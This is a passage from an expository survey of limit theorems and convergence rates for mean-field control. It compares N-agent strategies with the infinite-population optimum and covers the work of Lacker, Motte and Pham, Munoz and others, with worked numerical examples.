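Lacker (2016), in *Limit Theory for Controlled McKean-Vlasov Dynamics*, made this exchange of limit and maximum the central problem. Criens (2026), in *A Limit Theory for Controlled McKean-Vlasov SPDEs*, explains that it is harder than ordinary propagation of chaos because the controlled agents need not be exchangeable and because a small change in the empirical distribution can cause a large change in their actions.

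### Comparing sets of possible outcomes

Criens compares everything that N agents can do with everything an infinite population can do. Let K_N be the set of population behaviours that N agents can produce under some joint strategy, and let K be the corresponding set for mean-field control, including random choices among its members. A convergence theorem needs two properties:

- Any sequence of behaviours, one from each K_N, has a subsequence that converges, and every such limit belongs to K.
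- Every behaviour in K is the limit of behaviours from the sets K_N.

The first property means that finite populations cannot keep an advantage over the limit as N grows, and the second means that they can approximate any outcome attainable in the limit. If the reward is also continuous, the best value for N agents converges to the best value in the limit. When there is no control to choose, each set has a single member and the statement reduces to ordinary propagation of chaos. Criens proves this set-valued version for agents whose states are themselves functions of space, such as the density of a gas in a porous material.

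Lacker had already proved both properties for agents that move continuously in d-dimensional space over a fixed time T. Each agent's drift and noise depend on its own state, its own action and the distribution of states. The planner sees all the noise and maximises the average reward. Lacker tracks the empirical distribution of pairs, each made up of one agent's path and its actions over time. This distribution does not record which agent produced which pair, so the proof does not require the agents' strategies to be symmetric.

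Actions make limits hard to take because they can switch faster and faster. Suppose an agent moves at speed 1 when its action is 1 and stands still when its action is 0. If it switches every 0.01 seconds, its position stays within 0.005 of that of an agent moving steadily at speed ½. As the switching gets faster, the position converges even though the action, as a function of time, does not.

Relaxed controls solve this problem. A relaxed control specifies a probability distribution over actions at each time, instead of a single action. The rapid switching then converges to the relaxed control that puts probability ½ on each of the actions 0 and 1 at all times. This limit differs from always taking the action ½. If the reward for action a is a(1 − a), the relaxed control gives an average reward of 0, because actions 0 and 1 both have reward 0, whereas the action ½ gives a reward of ¼.

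The proof that finite populations keep no advantage has three steps.

1. Near-optimal strategies stay within bounds. Lacker assumes that very large actions cost more than they can earn. A comparison with a constant action then limits the average size of the actions, with the same limit for every N. Together with relaxed controls, this ensures that some subsequence of the empirical distributions converges.
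2. The limit obeys the mean-field dynamics. The planner can correlate the agents' actions, but it cannot correlate their future private shocks. The average of N such shocks has a variance of order 1/N under any joint strategy, so it vanishes.
3. The reward is continuous, so the values of the strategies converge to the value of the limit. That value cannot exceed the mean-field optimum.

Lacker's Theorem 2.11 shows that if the N-agent strategies are within ε_N of optimal and ε_N goes to zero, their empirical distributions approach the set of optimal mean-field controls. Theorem 2.12 gives the converse, that near-optimal N-agent strategies can approach any optimal mean-field control or any random choice among them. The populations therefore converge to the optimum if there is only one, but if there are two, a planner may toss a coin for the whole population, which makes the limit random even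 though both outcomes are optimal.

Under a further convexity condition, some optimal mean-field control assigns one ordinary action to each time and state, so the planner needs neither relaxed controls nor different roles in the limit.

The theorems assume that drift and noise are Lipschitz in the state and the distribution, and that rewards are continuous. They also assume independent starting states, a finite horizon and no common noise. They give no convergence rate, because compactness guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists but does not determine how large N must be for the values to be close.

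### Common noise and interaction through actions

*McKean-Vlasov optimal control* (Djete, Possamaï and Tan, 2020) extends the limit theorem to common noise and to agents that start from different distributions. The difference between the best N-agent value and the mean-field value for the average starting distribution still goes to zero, but the theorem again gives no rate of convergence.

With common noise, the relevant population distribution is conditional on the shared shocks, and conditional distributions can change discontinuously in the limit. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and everyone observes X/n. Everyone can work out X from X/n for any finite n, but X/n converges to 0 as n grows, and that limit contains no information about X. Djete, Possamaï and Tan therefore had to define relaxed controls more restrictively than in the case without common noise. They also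 assume that actions do not change how the common noise affects the agents.

Lacker's proof that relaxed and ordinary controls have the same best value relied on a result from an unpublished manuscript, which turned out to be wrong. Djete, Possamaï and Tan prove the equivalence in a different way.

The general model allows agents to affect one another through the distribution of actions, but the limit theorem excludes this interaction, which is common in cooperative learning problems, including the network link.

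The problem of the shared and private links shows why ordinary relaxed controls are not enough here. Suppose all senders switch together, very rapidly, between the two links. They earn 0 when on the shared link and 0.2 when on the private one, an average of 0.1. If half the senders use each link at every moment, the average reward is 0.35. Yet both cases give each sender the same relaxed control, with probability ½ on each link, because a relaxed control does not record which senders act at the same time.

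Djete (2020), in *Extended mean field control problem*, proves a limit theorem that covers interaction through actions. He tracks the whole distribution of states and actions over time and describes the population's movement with a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution evolves. The proof requires private noise that moves every agent in all directions at all times, so it excludes agents that move deterministically. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate either.

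### Comparing Bellman equations

In discrete time, a different argument gives a convergence rate. In *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls*, Motte and Pham (2019) had earlier proved convergence only for agents that share one open-loop policy. Their proof pairs each agent with a copy in the infinite population, and this pairing fails when agents have different roles or when their actions respond to other agents' shocks.

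*Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (Motte and Pham, 2022) removes the restriction. Each agent may have its own open-loop policy, which can depend on the past shocks and random draws of the entire population. This covers every strategy that reacts to the joint state, because the starting states, shocks and draws determine the joint state.

The state and action sets must be compact. An agent's next state and reward must be Lipschitz in its own state and action and in the joint distribution of states and actions, with constants K_F and K_f respectively. The next-state condition only has to hold on average over the private shock, so it allows finite state spaces.

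Let M_N be the largest expected Wasserstein distance between a distribution over state-action pairs and the empirical distribution of N independent draws from it. Motte and Pham's Theorem 2.1 states that for every starting configuration,

|V_N(μ) − v(μ)| ≤ C · M_N^κ,

where κ = 1 if 2K_F ≤ 1, and otherwise

κ = min(1, ln(1/γ) / ln(2K_F)).

The discount factor is γ, as before. (Motte and Pham call it β and use γ for the exponent.) The constant C does not depend on N.

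The proof relies on the fact that two contractions that are close have close fixed points. Let T_N be the operation that performs one sweep of value iteration in the N-agent problem. It shrinks differences by at least the factor γ, and V_N is its fixed point, which means that T_N V_N = V_N. Now put the mean-field value v into the N-agent Bellman equation, evaluating it at the empirical distribution of each joint state. Suppose that one sweep changes v by at most η. Then

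|v − V_N| ≤ |v − T_N v| + |T_N v − T_N V_N| ≤ η + γ |v − V_N|,

where |·| is the largest difference over all joint states. Rearranging gives

|v − V_N| ≤ η / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, the value gap is at most ten times the error from a single step, and we do not need to compare whole strategies.

Over a single step, a mean-field rule can exactly match a plan that gives agents different roles. If the planner tells 30 specific agents out of the 60 in some state to send fast, then under the matching mean-field rule each agent in that state sends fast with probability ½. Both put the same share of the population in each state-action pair, so they give the same average reward. With finitely many states and no common noise, the expected next distribution is also the same, and the actual one differs from it only because of the agents' private shocks.

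N agents may be unable to match a mean-field rule exactly, because only a whole number of them can take each action. Motte and Pham construct a random joint action whose expected distance from the rule's state-action distribution is at most 2M_N, so at least one possible joint action must be that close.

If D is the distance between the two state-action distributions, the one-step rewards differ by at most 2K_f D. The expected distance between the next distributions is at most

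(1 + K_F) M_N + 2K_F D.

The final ingredient is how much v changes when the distribution changes by this amount.

If v is Lipschitz, following the constants through the proof gives an explicit bound. Take γ = K_F = 0.5 and K_f = 1. The Lipschitz constant of v is then at most 4, and the two directions give

v − 22 M_N ≤ V_N ≤ v + 6 M_N.

With four states and two actions, M_N is at most 2.65/√N. Therefore, with at least about 25,000 agents, no joint strategy can beat the mean-field value by more than 0.1. It takes about 340,000 agents to guarantee that the best joint strategy is no more than 0.1 below the mean-field value.

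### The exponent and long horizons

For longer horizons, v may not be Lipschitz. If two infinite populations start from distributions a small distance d apart and receive the same open-loop instructions, the distance between them can grow by a factor of 2K_F at each step. One K_F comes from the difference in the agents' own states and the other from the difference in the populations they respond to.

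If γ · 2K_F is above 1, the earlier argument for shared policies under weak discounting applies, with 2K_F in place of L. The distance may reach its maximum after about ln(1/d)/ln(2K_F) steps, when later rewards have weight about d^κ. The two values can therefore differ by an amount of order d^κ, which is much larger than d if κ is small. Motte and Pham proved this property of v in their 2019 paper, and the theorem's exponent comes from it.

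For γ = 0.9 and K_F = 1,

κ = 0.105 / 0.693 ≈ 0.152.

If the state and action sets are finite, M_N falls as N^(−1/2), so the upper bound on the value gap falls only as N^(−0.076). Going from 100 to 10,000 agents lowers the bound by 30%, and reducing it tenfold takes about 14 trillion times as many agents.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | κ for K_F = 1 | Value gap bound | Increase in N that halves the bound |
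|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 steps | 0.515 | N^(−0.257) | 15 times |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.152 | N^(−0.076) | 9,100 times |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.074 | N^(−0.037) | 140 million times |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0145 | N^(−0.007) | 3 × 10^41 times |

The increase in the last column grows exponentially with the effective horizon. Convergence is even slower with continuous states. If states and actions together have six dimensions, M_N falls like N^(−1/6), and for γ = 0.9 the bound falls like N^(−0.025). For long horizons, the theorem proves that the best values converge, but its bound is almost useless for a population of realistic size.

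The actual gap can be far smaller. One example is a problem with finitely many states and actions in which agents never change state. Two agents in different states stay in different states, so K_F cannot be below 1, and with K_F = 1 and γ = 0.9 the theorem guarantees only a rate of N^(−0.076). But errors do not accumulate in this problem, and the planner only has to round the number of agents taking each action, so the gap is at most of order 1/N.

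Much of this pessimism comes from using one constant for two effects. Let c measure how strongly an agent's next state depends on its current state, and C_μ how strongly it depends on the population. The distance between two populations grows by a factor of at most c + C_μ per step, and the same proof works with c + C_μ in place of 2K_F. For agents that never move, c + C_μ = 1, so κ rises from 0.152 to 1.

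Even this version has a slow rate when the dynamics amplify differences, and sometimes the actual error shrinks that slowly. In the earlier example where each agent adopts the majority state among three randomly chosen agents, c = 0 and C_μ = 1.5. For γ = 0.9, the original exponent gives a bound of order N^(−0.048), and the sharper one gives N^(−0.13), which matches the actual error found earlier. The agents in this example have no actions to choose, so a better treatment of joint strategies could not improve the rate. A faster general rate needs an extra assumption, such as that the influence of the population's past states fades over time.

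Later work on the same kind of problem still has the slow exponent. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that differ from one another, but the exponent is still of the form min(1, ln(1/γ)/ln(2L_f)), where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Faster rates are known for some continuous-time problems with a fixed, finite horizon. In discrete time, a fixed horizon of T steps also restores the full rate M_N, but the constant can grow like (2γK_F)^T. For γ = 0.9 and K_F = 1, this factor is about 360 at T = 10 and 3 × 10^25 at T = 100.

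## The best possible rate for continuous states

Motte and Pham's bound on the value gap shrinks very slowly as N grows when the horizon is long. The known rates are much faster for agents that move continuously in space over a fixed period. In July 2026, Munoz found the best possible rate for a broad class of such problems (*The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control*). The rate depends on d, the dimension of one agent's state, and when d = 1 it is faster than independent sampling would allow.

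### Steering particles at a cost

The agents, usually called particles here, move in a d-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined, so that a particle leaving on one side re-enters on the other. The position of particle i follows

dX^i = α^i dt + √2 dW^i,

where α^i is the velocity that the planner chooses and W^i is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The Brownian motions are independent. Up to a fixed time T, the planner minimises

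E[ ∫ ( (1/N) Σ_i L(X^i, α^i) + F(μ_N) ) dt + G(μ_N at time T) ].

The function L is the cost of steering, for example ½|α|². The shared costs F and G depend on the empirical distribution μ_N. If the particles are delivery drones, G could be the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and the distribution of expected orders. V_N and v now denote the lowest costs of the N-particle and mean-field problems, so smaller values are better.

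In the mean-field problem the planner chooses a velocity for every time and place. The population then follows a deterministic Fokker–Planck equation, in which mass moves with the chosen velocity and spreads out like heat.

### The easy and the hard inequality

Bounding the difference between V_N and v requires two inequalities. The easy one, V_N ≤ v + error, means that N particles can do nearly as well as the infinite population. To prove it, we let N independent particles follow a nearly optimal mean-field control. Their expected average steering cost equals the mean-field steering cost, so only the shared costs differ. If F and G are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, that difference is at most of the order of the sampling error for N independent particles. As before, this is N^(−1/2) for d = 1 and N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. For d = 2 the sharp rate is N^(−1/2) √log N, slightly better than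 Fournier and Guillin's bound.

The hard inequality, v ≤ V_N + error, means that N particles cannot do much better than the infinite population. The N-particle planner can correlate the particles' movements, so no law of large numbers applies to their positions, but the mean-field planner still has to match the resulting cost with a deterministic flow.

The difficulty comes from the private noise. *Quantitative convergence for mean field control with common noise* (Cecchin, Daudin and colleagues, 2024) shows that v ≤ V_N holds without any error when there is no private noise. The N particles are then point masses of size 1/N moving along chosen paths, which is an admissible mean-field flow. With private noise, mass in the mean-field problem has to spread out, while each of the N particles remains a point.

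### From smooth problems to a conjecture

Germain, Pham and Warin showed that the gap is of order 1/N if v is smooth. They substitute v into the equation that V_N satisfies, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. Because each particle has mass 1/N, its noise produces an extra term of size 1/N² that the limit equation lacks. The N particles together produce an error of order 1/N, which they then add up over time.

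A small example on a line shows this. Let steering cost ½α², and let G be half the square of the particles' average position, which starts at 0. An infinite population stays centred at no cost. In a finite population, noise moves the average, and the best the planner can achieve is

V_N = ln(1 + T)/N,

or 0.69/N for T = 1. Without steering, the cost would be 1/N.

According to *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Control with Non-Convex Data* (2023), the rate 1/N is optimal when the value v is smooth, which is usually the case if the costs are smooth and convex. Without convexity, two different plans can be equally good for the same starting distribution. At that distribution v can have a kink, where the second derivatives used in the argument do not exist.

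In *An algebraic convergence rate for the optimal control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics* (2023), Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues proved the first general rate that did not require a smooth v. They divide the particles into subgroups with similar controls and prove a form of propagation of chaos within each subgroup. This gives a bound of order N^(−β), where the exponent β depends only on d. They do not calculate β, but they describe it as clearly not optimal.

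Daudin, Delarue and Jackson then obtained an exponent arbitrarily close to 2/(3d + 6) for the hard inequality, for costs that are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance and semiconcave (they may have downward kinks but not upward ones). Their proof replaces v with a smoother function, which loses some accuracy, and they conjectured that the true rate is N^(−1/d). Cecchin and colleagues refined the method and, when the strength of the private noise is constant, reached 1/(d + 7) for even d and 1/(d + 6) for odd d. This improves the earlier exponent only from d = 7 upwards, although they present it as a sharper estimate in general. In three dimensions, the new exponent is 1/9, which is worse than the earlier 2/15.

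### Munoz's theorem

Munoz proves the conjectured rate for d ≥ 3 and finds the exact rate for d = 2. The theorem assumes that F and G are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance and that the steering cost is uniformly convex and regular enough, as ½|α|² is. It does not require semiconcavity. For every starting time and every starting configuration of the particles,

|V_N − v| ≤ C r_N,

where r_N is the sampling error given above and C does not depend on N. For d ≥ 2, no faster rate holds for the whole class. For d = 1, the optimal exponent is 4/7 instead of 1/2, and the bound is

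|V_N − v| ≤ C N^(−4/7) (log(1 + N))^(1/7).

Munoz conjectures that the logarithm is unnecessary. The bound C r_N also holds, with the same C, when additive common noise of any strength moves all the particles together.

The following table shows how many particles each rate requires for a nominal error of 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| d | Optimal rate | N for error 0.01 | Best earlier rate | N for error 0.01 |
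|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−4/7), up to a logarithm | 3,200 | N^(−2/9) | 10^9 |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) √log N | 117,000 | N^(−1/6) | 10^12 |
| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 10^6 | N^(−2/15) | 10^15 |
| 10 | N^(−1/10) | 10^20 | N^(−1/17) | 10^34 |

The earlier rates for d = 1, 2 and 3 are from Daudin, Delarue and Jackson, without the arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, and the rate for d = 10 is from Cecchin and colleagues. Including the logarithm raises the number for d = 1 to about 5,400, compared with 10,000 for independent sampling.

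For d ≥ 3, a simple example shows why the rate cannot be faster. All particles start at the same point, and the only shared cost is the Wasserstein distance at time T from the distribution that unsteered particles would have in the limit. An infinite population reaches that distribution without steering, so v = 0. But N particles occupy at most N points, so most of the space is at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from the nearest particle. The cost is therefore at least of that order, however the planner steers.

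The example for d = 2 instead uses a running cost equal to the distance from the uniform distribution. Particles on a regular grid are within order N^(−1/2) of uniform, but the noise keeps destroying the grid. Munoz proves that steering cannot suppress the new irregularities fast enough to remove the factor √log N without too large a control cost.

The finite population does worse than the infinite one in these examples and in the one-dimensional example below. The examples show that the two-sided bound is optimal, but they do not show that N particles can ever do better than the limit by as much as the hard inequality allows.

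### The shadow flow

Because v is a minimum over all mean-field plans, one plan whose cost is close to that of the N particles is enough to prove the hard inequality. Munoz constructs such a plan, called a shadow flow, for each outcome of the particles' random shocks.

The construction starts with any control with bounded velocities and one fixed outcome of the shocks. It gives each particle a piece of mass 1/N, initially at the particle's own position, and divides time into short intervals of length h. Each interval has three steps.

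1. Each piece moves with the velocity that the planner gives its particle.
2. Each piece also spreads out like heat, instead of copying its particle's random movement.
3. At the end of the interval, the total mass is cut into N new pieces of mass 1/N, one for each particle, so that the average distance between pieces and particles is as small as possible.

The last step cuts the mass into new pieces without moving it, so it carries no penalty. Suppose noise has carried one particle from left to right and another from right to left. The population looks the same as before, but each old piece would now follow instructions meant for a particle on the other side. Cutting the mass again assigns the mass on the right to the particle now on the right. The average distance between pieces and particles then always stays within order √h of the smallest possible, and h goes to zero at the end of the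 proof.

Where several pieces overlap, the velocity of the flow is a weighted average of their velocities. The flow therefore satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation with a bounded velocity, so it is an admissible mean-field plan. Because L is convex, averaging the velocities raises the steering cost by at most an error proportional to the distance between pieces and particles.

It remains to show that the flow stays close to the particles. Let f(t) be the expected Wasserstein distance between them at time t. Munoz smooths the difference between the two distributions over a length of order √ε and obtains, once h has gone to zero,

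f(t) ≤ C√ε + C Θ(ε)/√N + C ∫ f(s)/√(t − s) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The first term is the error from smoothing. The second comes from the random movements that the pieces do not copy. As in Lacker's proof, these average out because the planner cannot correlate the particles' future shocks. The integral accounts for velocities acting on pieces that are not exactly where their particles are.

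The factor Θ(ε) is 1 for d = 1, √log(1 + 1/ε) for d = 2 and ε^(−(d−2)/4) for d ≥ 3. In three dimensions, choosing ε = N^(−2/3) makes the first two terms both N^(−1/3). Grönwall's inequality, which applies when the bound on a quantity depends on the quantity itself, then shows that f is at most a constant times these terms.

That constant can be large. If the coefficient of the integral is 1, the feedback multiplies the error bound by up to 46 for T = 1 and about 1,070 for T = 2. The particle counts in the table are therefore useful for comparing dimensions, but they don't guarantee an error of 0.01.

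The construction applies to any bounded control. To reach the best value, Munoz approximates F and G by smooth costs, for which the optimal velocities have a bound that does not depend on N.

### Why cooperation helps in one dimension

N carefully placed points can represent a distribution more accurately than N random draws. On the unit interval, 100 evenly spaced points are at a Wasserstein distance of 0.0025 from the uniform distribution, while 100 random points are typically about 0.031 away. For N points on the interval, the error is of order 1/N if they are well placed and 1/√N if they are random.

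Coordinating the placement of the points improves the exponent only in one dimension. For d = 2, the two errors differ only by a factor of √log N. For d ≥ 3, both are of order N^(−1/d) when the target distribution has a density, because even the best placement leaves gaps of that size.

Noise constantly disturbs the particles' even spacing, and correcting it takes steering. The exponent 4/7 results from the best compromise between accuracy and the amount of steering.

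For the hard inequality, Munoz splits the difference between the particles and the shadow flow into waves of different lengths. Diffusion quickly flattens the short waves but not the long ones, so Munoz gives the shadow flow an extra velocity that counteracts the K longest. This adds a steering cost of order K³/N and leaves an error of order 1/√(NK). The two terms are equal, at N^(−4/7), when K = N^(1/7). With ten million particles and constants of 1, K is 10 and the error is 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for independent sampling.

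The extra velocity depends on future shocks, which a planner of real particles could not know. It can do so here because the shadow flow is planned for one fixed outcome of the shocks, and every such flow is an admissible deterministic flow in the mean-field problem.

The easy inequality also needs a new proof in one dimension, because independent particles give a rate no better than 1/√N. For this inequality, the control must work for real particles and cannot use knowledge of the future. Munoz draws the particles' positions jointly from a Gibbs distribution, which makes configurations exponentially less likely the further they are from uniform. A quantile map then turns the nearly uniform configuration into one that follows the desired mean-field flow.

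A parameter ς sets how strongly the Gibbs distribution favours even spacing. The expected distance from the flow is of order (Nς)^(−1/3), and maintaining the spacing adds a term (ς/N)² log N. The two terms are equal up to logarithms at ς = N^(5/7), which again gives the rate N^(−4/7).

To prove that no better exponent is possible, Munoz takes a steering cost of ½α² and a running cost equal to the distance from the uniform distribution. For this problem,

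V_N = −(2/N) log E exp( −(N/2) ∫ distance dt ),

where the expectation is over particles that nobody steers. The formula turns a question about the best control into one about how rarely unsteered particles stay evenly spread. For N = R^7, Munoz finds nearly uniform starting configurations for which the expectation is at most about exp(−cTR³), so V_N is at least of order R³/N = N^(−4/7). The mean-field cost from the same start is only a small fraction of this.

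### Smooth costs and the region of strong regularity

The slow rates in high dimensions apply to costs that can depend on fine details of the distribution. For sufficiently smooth costs, Daudin, Delarue and Jackson proved a rate of N^(−1/2) in every dimension, even without convexity. (The required smoothness increases with d.)

It is less clear whether this rate is optimal. *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) states that an example by Daudin, Delarue and Jackson rules out any faster rate, even for smooth costs. But Cecchin and colleagues, who include Daudin and Jackson, say the example shows this at least if problems without any steering are allowed.

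A calculation with a kinked cost shows why steering matters. Let G be minus the absolute value of the average position on a line, which rewards the population for moving in either direction, and let the average start at 0 with T = 1. Without steering, v = 0, while random fluctuations give a finite population

V_N = −1.13/√N.

If steering carries a penalty of ½α², the planner can steer an infinite population in either direction, and v = −½. For large N, a finite population achieves about −½ − 1.39/N. It gains much less from fluctuations because the planner would have moved the average away from 0 anyway.

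The version without steering converges at the slow rate only near the kink. With 10,000 particles, the difference between V_N and v is 0.011 if the average starts at 0, but only about 0.0000015 if it starts at 0.05.

Something similar holds for smooth costs in general. Cardaliaguet and Souganidis (2022), in *Regularity of the value function and quantitative propagation of chaos*, identify a region of starting times and distributions from which the optimal mean-field plan is unique and v is smooth. This region of strong regularity is open and dense, so every distribution outside it has distributions inside it arbitrarily close by. Inside the region, Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that

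|V_N − v| ≤ C/N,

with the same C throughout any compact part of the region (compact in a Wasserstein distance slightly stronger than the usual quadratic one).

For smooth costs, the inequality V_N ≤ v + C/N holds everywhere, so a finite population never does worse than the limit by more than order 1/N. The new part is the opposite inequality. The proof surrounds the optimal mean-field path with a narrow tube in which v is smooth. While the N particles' distribution stays in the tube, the argument for smooth problems gives an error of order 1/N. The probability of leaving it is at most of order N^(−γ) for some γ > 0, and after leaving, the error is no larger than the earlier general bound. The error near the path is therefore at most of order

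1/N + N^(−γ) × (error in the wider tube).

Applying this to ever narrower tubes shrinks the error bound by another factor N^(−γ) each time, and after finitely many tubes the error is of order 1/N.

This does not contradict the rate N^(−1/d), because Munoz's examples use costs that are Lipschitz but not smooth. A planner would have to know that the starting distribution is well inside the region before relying on the faster rate, since the constant C may grow without bound near the edge, and an open dense set need not contain most of a space by volume.

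### Finitely many states

If each agent has finitely many states, the rate is 1/√N regardless of the number of states. *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (Cecchin, 2021) proves this for agents that jump between states in continuous time over a fixed horizon. Costs and transition rates must be Lipschitz in the population's distribution, but no convexity is needed. Cardaliaguet and colleagues also credit Kolokoltsov with a rate of this order.

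The possible distributions of N agents form a grid with spacing 1/N. Cecchin shows that the equation for V_N on this grid is a finite-difference approximation to the equation for v. For solutions with kinks, the standard error bound for such approximations scales as the square root of the spacing, so the bound here is of order 1/√N. Under additional convexity assumptions, v is smooth, as in the continuous problem.

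The exponent of 1/2 is much better than Motte and Pham's for long discounted horizons. But Cecchin's horizon is fixed, and with a fixed horizon the full rate also holds in discrete time.

Cecchin also proves that the N agents lose nothing by sharing one policy that depends on time, an agent's own state and the empirical distribution. Different roles helped in the discrete-time coin-toss example because all agents acted at once and the reward depended on how many chose each action. In Cecchin's model, agents almost never jump at the same time, and an agent's action does not directly affect the others. The planner can therefore choose the best action for each agent separately, and agents in the same state face the same choice.

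## Using the mean-field strategy with finitely many agents

Bounds on the value gap limit the difference between the best value for N agents, V_N, and the mean-field value, v. A group that has solved the mean-field problem also needs to know its policy loss, which is the value it gives up by using the mean-field policy instead of its best joint strategy. The policy loss can be large even if the value gap is zero.

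In favourable cases a short argument bounds it. Let u_N^π and v^π again be the values of a shared policy π for N agents and in the limit. Suppose they differ by at most e for every policy in some class, and that π is within ε of the best mean-field value. Then, for any other policy π′ in the class,

u_N^π ≥ v^π − e ≥ v^π′ − ε − e ≥ u_N^π′ − ε − 2e.

So π is (ε + 2e)-optimal for N agents, but only among the shared policies in the class. To compare it with every joint strategy, we also need to know that no joint strategy beats v by more than e:

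u_N^π ≥ v^π − e ≥ v − ε − e ≥ V_N − ε − 2e.

The first step uses the error of the particular policy the agents will follow, so the bound on V_N alone would not be enough.

### Building a strategy for N agents

Motte and Pham give two ways to turn a mean-field policy into a strategy for N agents and compare both with every joint strategy, including those in which agents have different roles.

In the first (Theorem 2.2), a planner uses the joint state to compute the share of the population that the mean-field policy would put in each state-action pair. It then assigns each agent an action so that the actual shares are as close as possible to those targets in Wasserstein distance. If half of the 61 agents in some state should send fast under the policy, the planner picks 30 or 31 of them to do so.

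In the second (Theorem 2.3), each agent puts its own state and the current empirical distribution into the mean-field policy and draws its action privately, rather than being assigned one. The theorem requires that similar states lead to similar actions on average, which always holds when the state space is finite.

Both constructions lose at most a constant times (ε + M_N^κ), where M_N is the sampling error and κ is the exponent from the value theorem. For long horizons, this bound therefore converges as slowly as the bound on the value gap.

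Unlike the shared-policy bound of Gu and colleagues, neither theorem requires the policy to vary smoothly with the population's distribution. However, both require the policy to be ε-optimal in a stricter sense. Applying it for one step and then continuing optimally must lose at most ε at every distribution, so doing well from one starting point is not enough.

The proof uses this one-step property. If a strategy loses at most η in one step from any joint state, its total loss is at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ). The constants are explicit in the earlier example with γ = K_F = 0.5 and K_f = 1, where v has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4. Let D be the expected distance between the actual state-action shares and the target shares. An optimal mean-field policy then falls short of v by at most 8D + 6M_N, and the best joint strategy exceeds v by at most 6M_N. The policy loss is at most

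8D + 12M_N.

With four states and two actions, a planner who rounds to whole agents is off by at most half an agent per state, so D is at most 2/N. If each agent draws its own action privately, D is at most 1/√N. Guaranteeing a policy loss of at most 0.1 takes about 101,000 agents with a planner and 158,000 without one. The difference is modest because most of the bound comes from M_N, which covers the private shocks that occur after the agents act.

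Motte and Pham warn that finding the closest assignment can be difficult in practice. For finite state and action sets, though, simple rounding is accurate enough.

### An even split between two options

The size of the policy loss depends heavily on the reward. In the earlier coin-toss example, each of N agents chooses one of two options, where N is even. The reward depends only on the share m that chooses the first option, and is highest at m = 1/2. Having each agent toss a fair coin is optimal in the mean-field problem, but N agents can do better if a coordinator assigns half of them to each option.

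With the reward −(m − ½)², the coin policy's expected loss is the variance of m, which is 1/(4N). With the earlier example's reward, −|m − ½|, the expected loss is about 0.40/√N.

Now let the reward be 1 for an exact split and 0 otherwise. The chance that N coins split evenly is about 0.80/√N, or 0.08 for 100 agents, while assigning roles to the agents succeeds every time. The mean-field value and the best value for N agents are both 1, so the value gap is zero, but the coin policy loses 0.92 with 100 agents and more as N grows.

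The effect is the opposite if the reward has no penalty while m stays within 0.1 of ½ and, beyond that, a penalty equal to the excess distance. The coin flips then lead to a penalty only when m leaves this band, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N.

| Reward | Loss, 10 agents | Loss, 100 agents | Loss, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance from ½ | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
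| Minus the distance from ½ | 0.123 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Minus the distance beyond a band of 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.0008 | below 10^−86 |
| 1 for an exact split, otherwise 0 | 0.754 | 0.920 | 0.992 |

The agents make the same random errors in all four rows. These errors barely reduce a reward that is flat around the optimum. If the reward has a kink there, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and if it has a jump, any error, however small, loses the entire reward. The theorems of Motte and Pham cover the first three rewards, which are Lipschitz, but not the fourth.

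When N is odd, the agents cannot split exactly in half, but they can get within 1/(2N) of an even split. With the continuous rewards, the best value therefore still converges to the mean-field value of 0. With the exact-split reward, the best value is 1 for 100 agents, 0 for 101 and 1 for 102, so it does not converge. Continuity is therefore necessary for the values to converge, as well as for the policy.

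Whether assigning roles is worthwhile also depends on the reward. With 100 agents and the squared penalty, it lowers the average penalty by 0.0025 per step, which a planner might consider too little to justify the effort. If the reward requires an exact split, a group whose agents only toss new coins at each step will rarely succeed.

### Reacting to the population or following the predicted path

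Without common noise, the agents can either put the observed distribution into the policy at every step or follow the timetable described earlier, which uses the predicted distribution and so doesn't require them to observe the population.

| Way of acting | What each agent needs |
|---|---|
| Assigned actions | Its own instruction, from a planner who sees the joint state |
| Reacting to the population | Its own state, the current empirical distribution and a private random draw |
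| Following the predicted path | Its own state, the time, the precomputed rules and a private random draw |

Reacting and following the predicted path give different results only in a finite population, where agents that react can correct random deviations. Recall the particles on a line that pay ½α² for steering and, at time T, half the square of their average position. If the average starts at 0, the predicted path stays there and prescribes no steering, which costs T/N. The reactive mean-field policy steers every particle with velocity

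−(current average) / (1 + T − t).

This strategy is also the best one for N particles, so its policy loss is zero and its cost is ln(1 + T)/N, as found earlier. For T = 10, the cost is 2.4/N, compared with 10/N on the predicted path.

The difference is much greater if the dynamics amplify deviations. Suppose the population's average grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, each agent receives an independent shock of variance 1 per step, and steering is not penalized. Agents that cancel the observed deviation at each step keep the average within about 1/√N of its target. If they follow the predicted path instead, the variance of the average is about 2,660 times larger after ten steps. With 10,000 agents, the typical deviation is 0.52 instead of 0.01.

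Reacting to the current split can even replace assigned roles. In the even-split problem, suppose each agent remembers which option it took last. After one round of coin tosses, agents on the less popular option stay, and each agent on the more popular one switches with probability (m − ½)/m, where m is that option's share, so that on average the right number move. With 100 agents, it takes about three further steps on average to reach an exact split, after which everyone stays. With the exact-split reward and γ = 0.9, this rule collects about 7.5 of a possible 10, while tossing fresh coins at every step collects 0.8. Both rules are optimal in the mean-field problem, so a planner who looks only at the limit has no reason to prefer the first.

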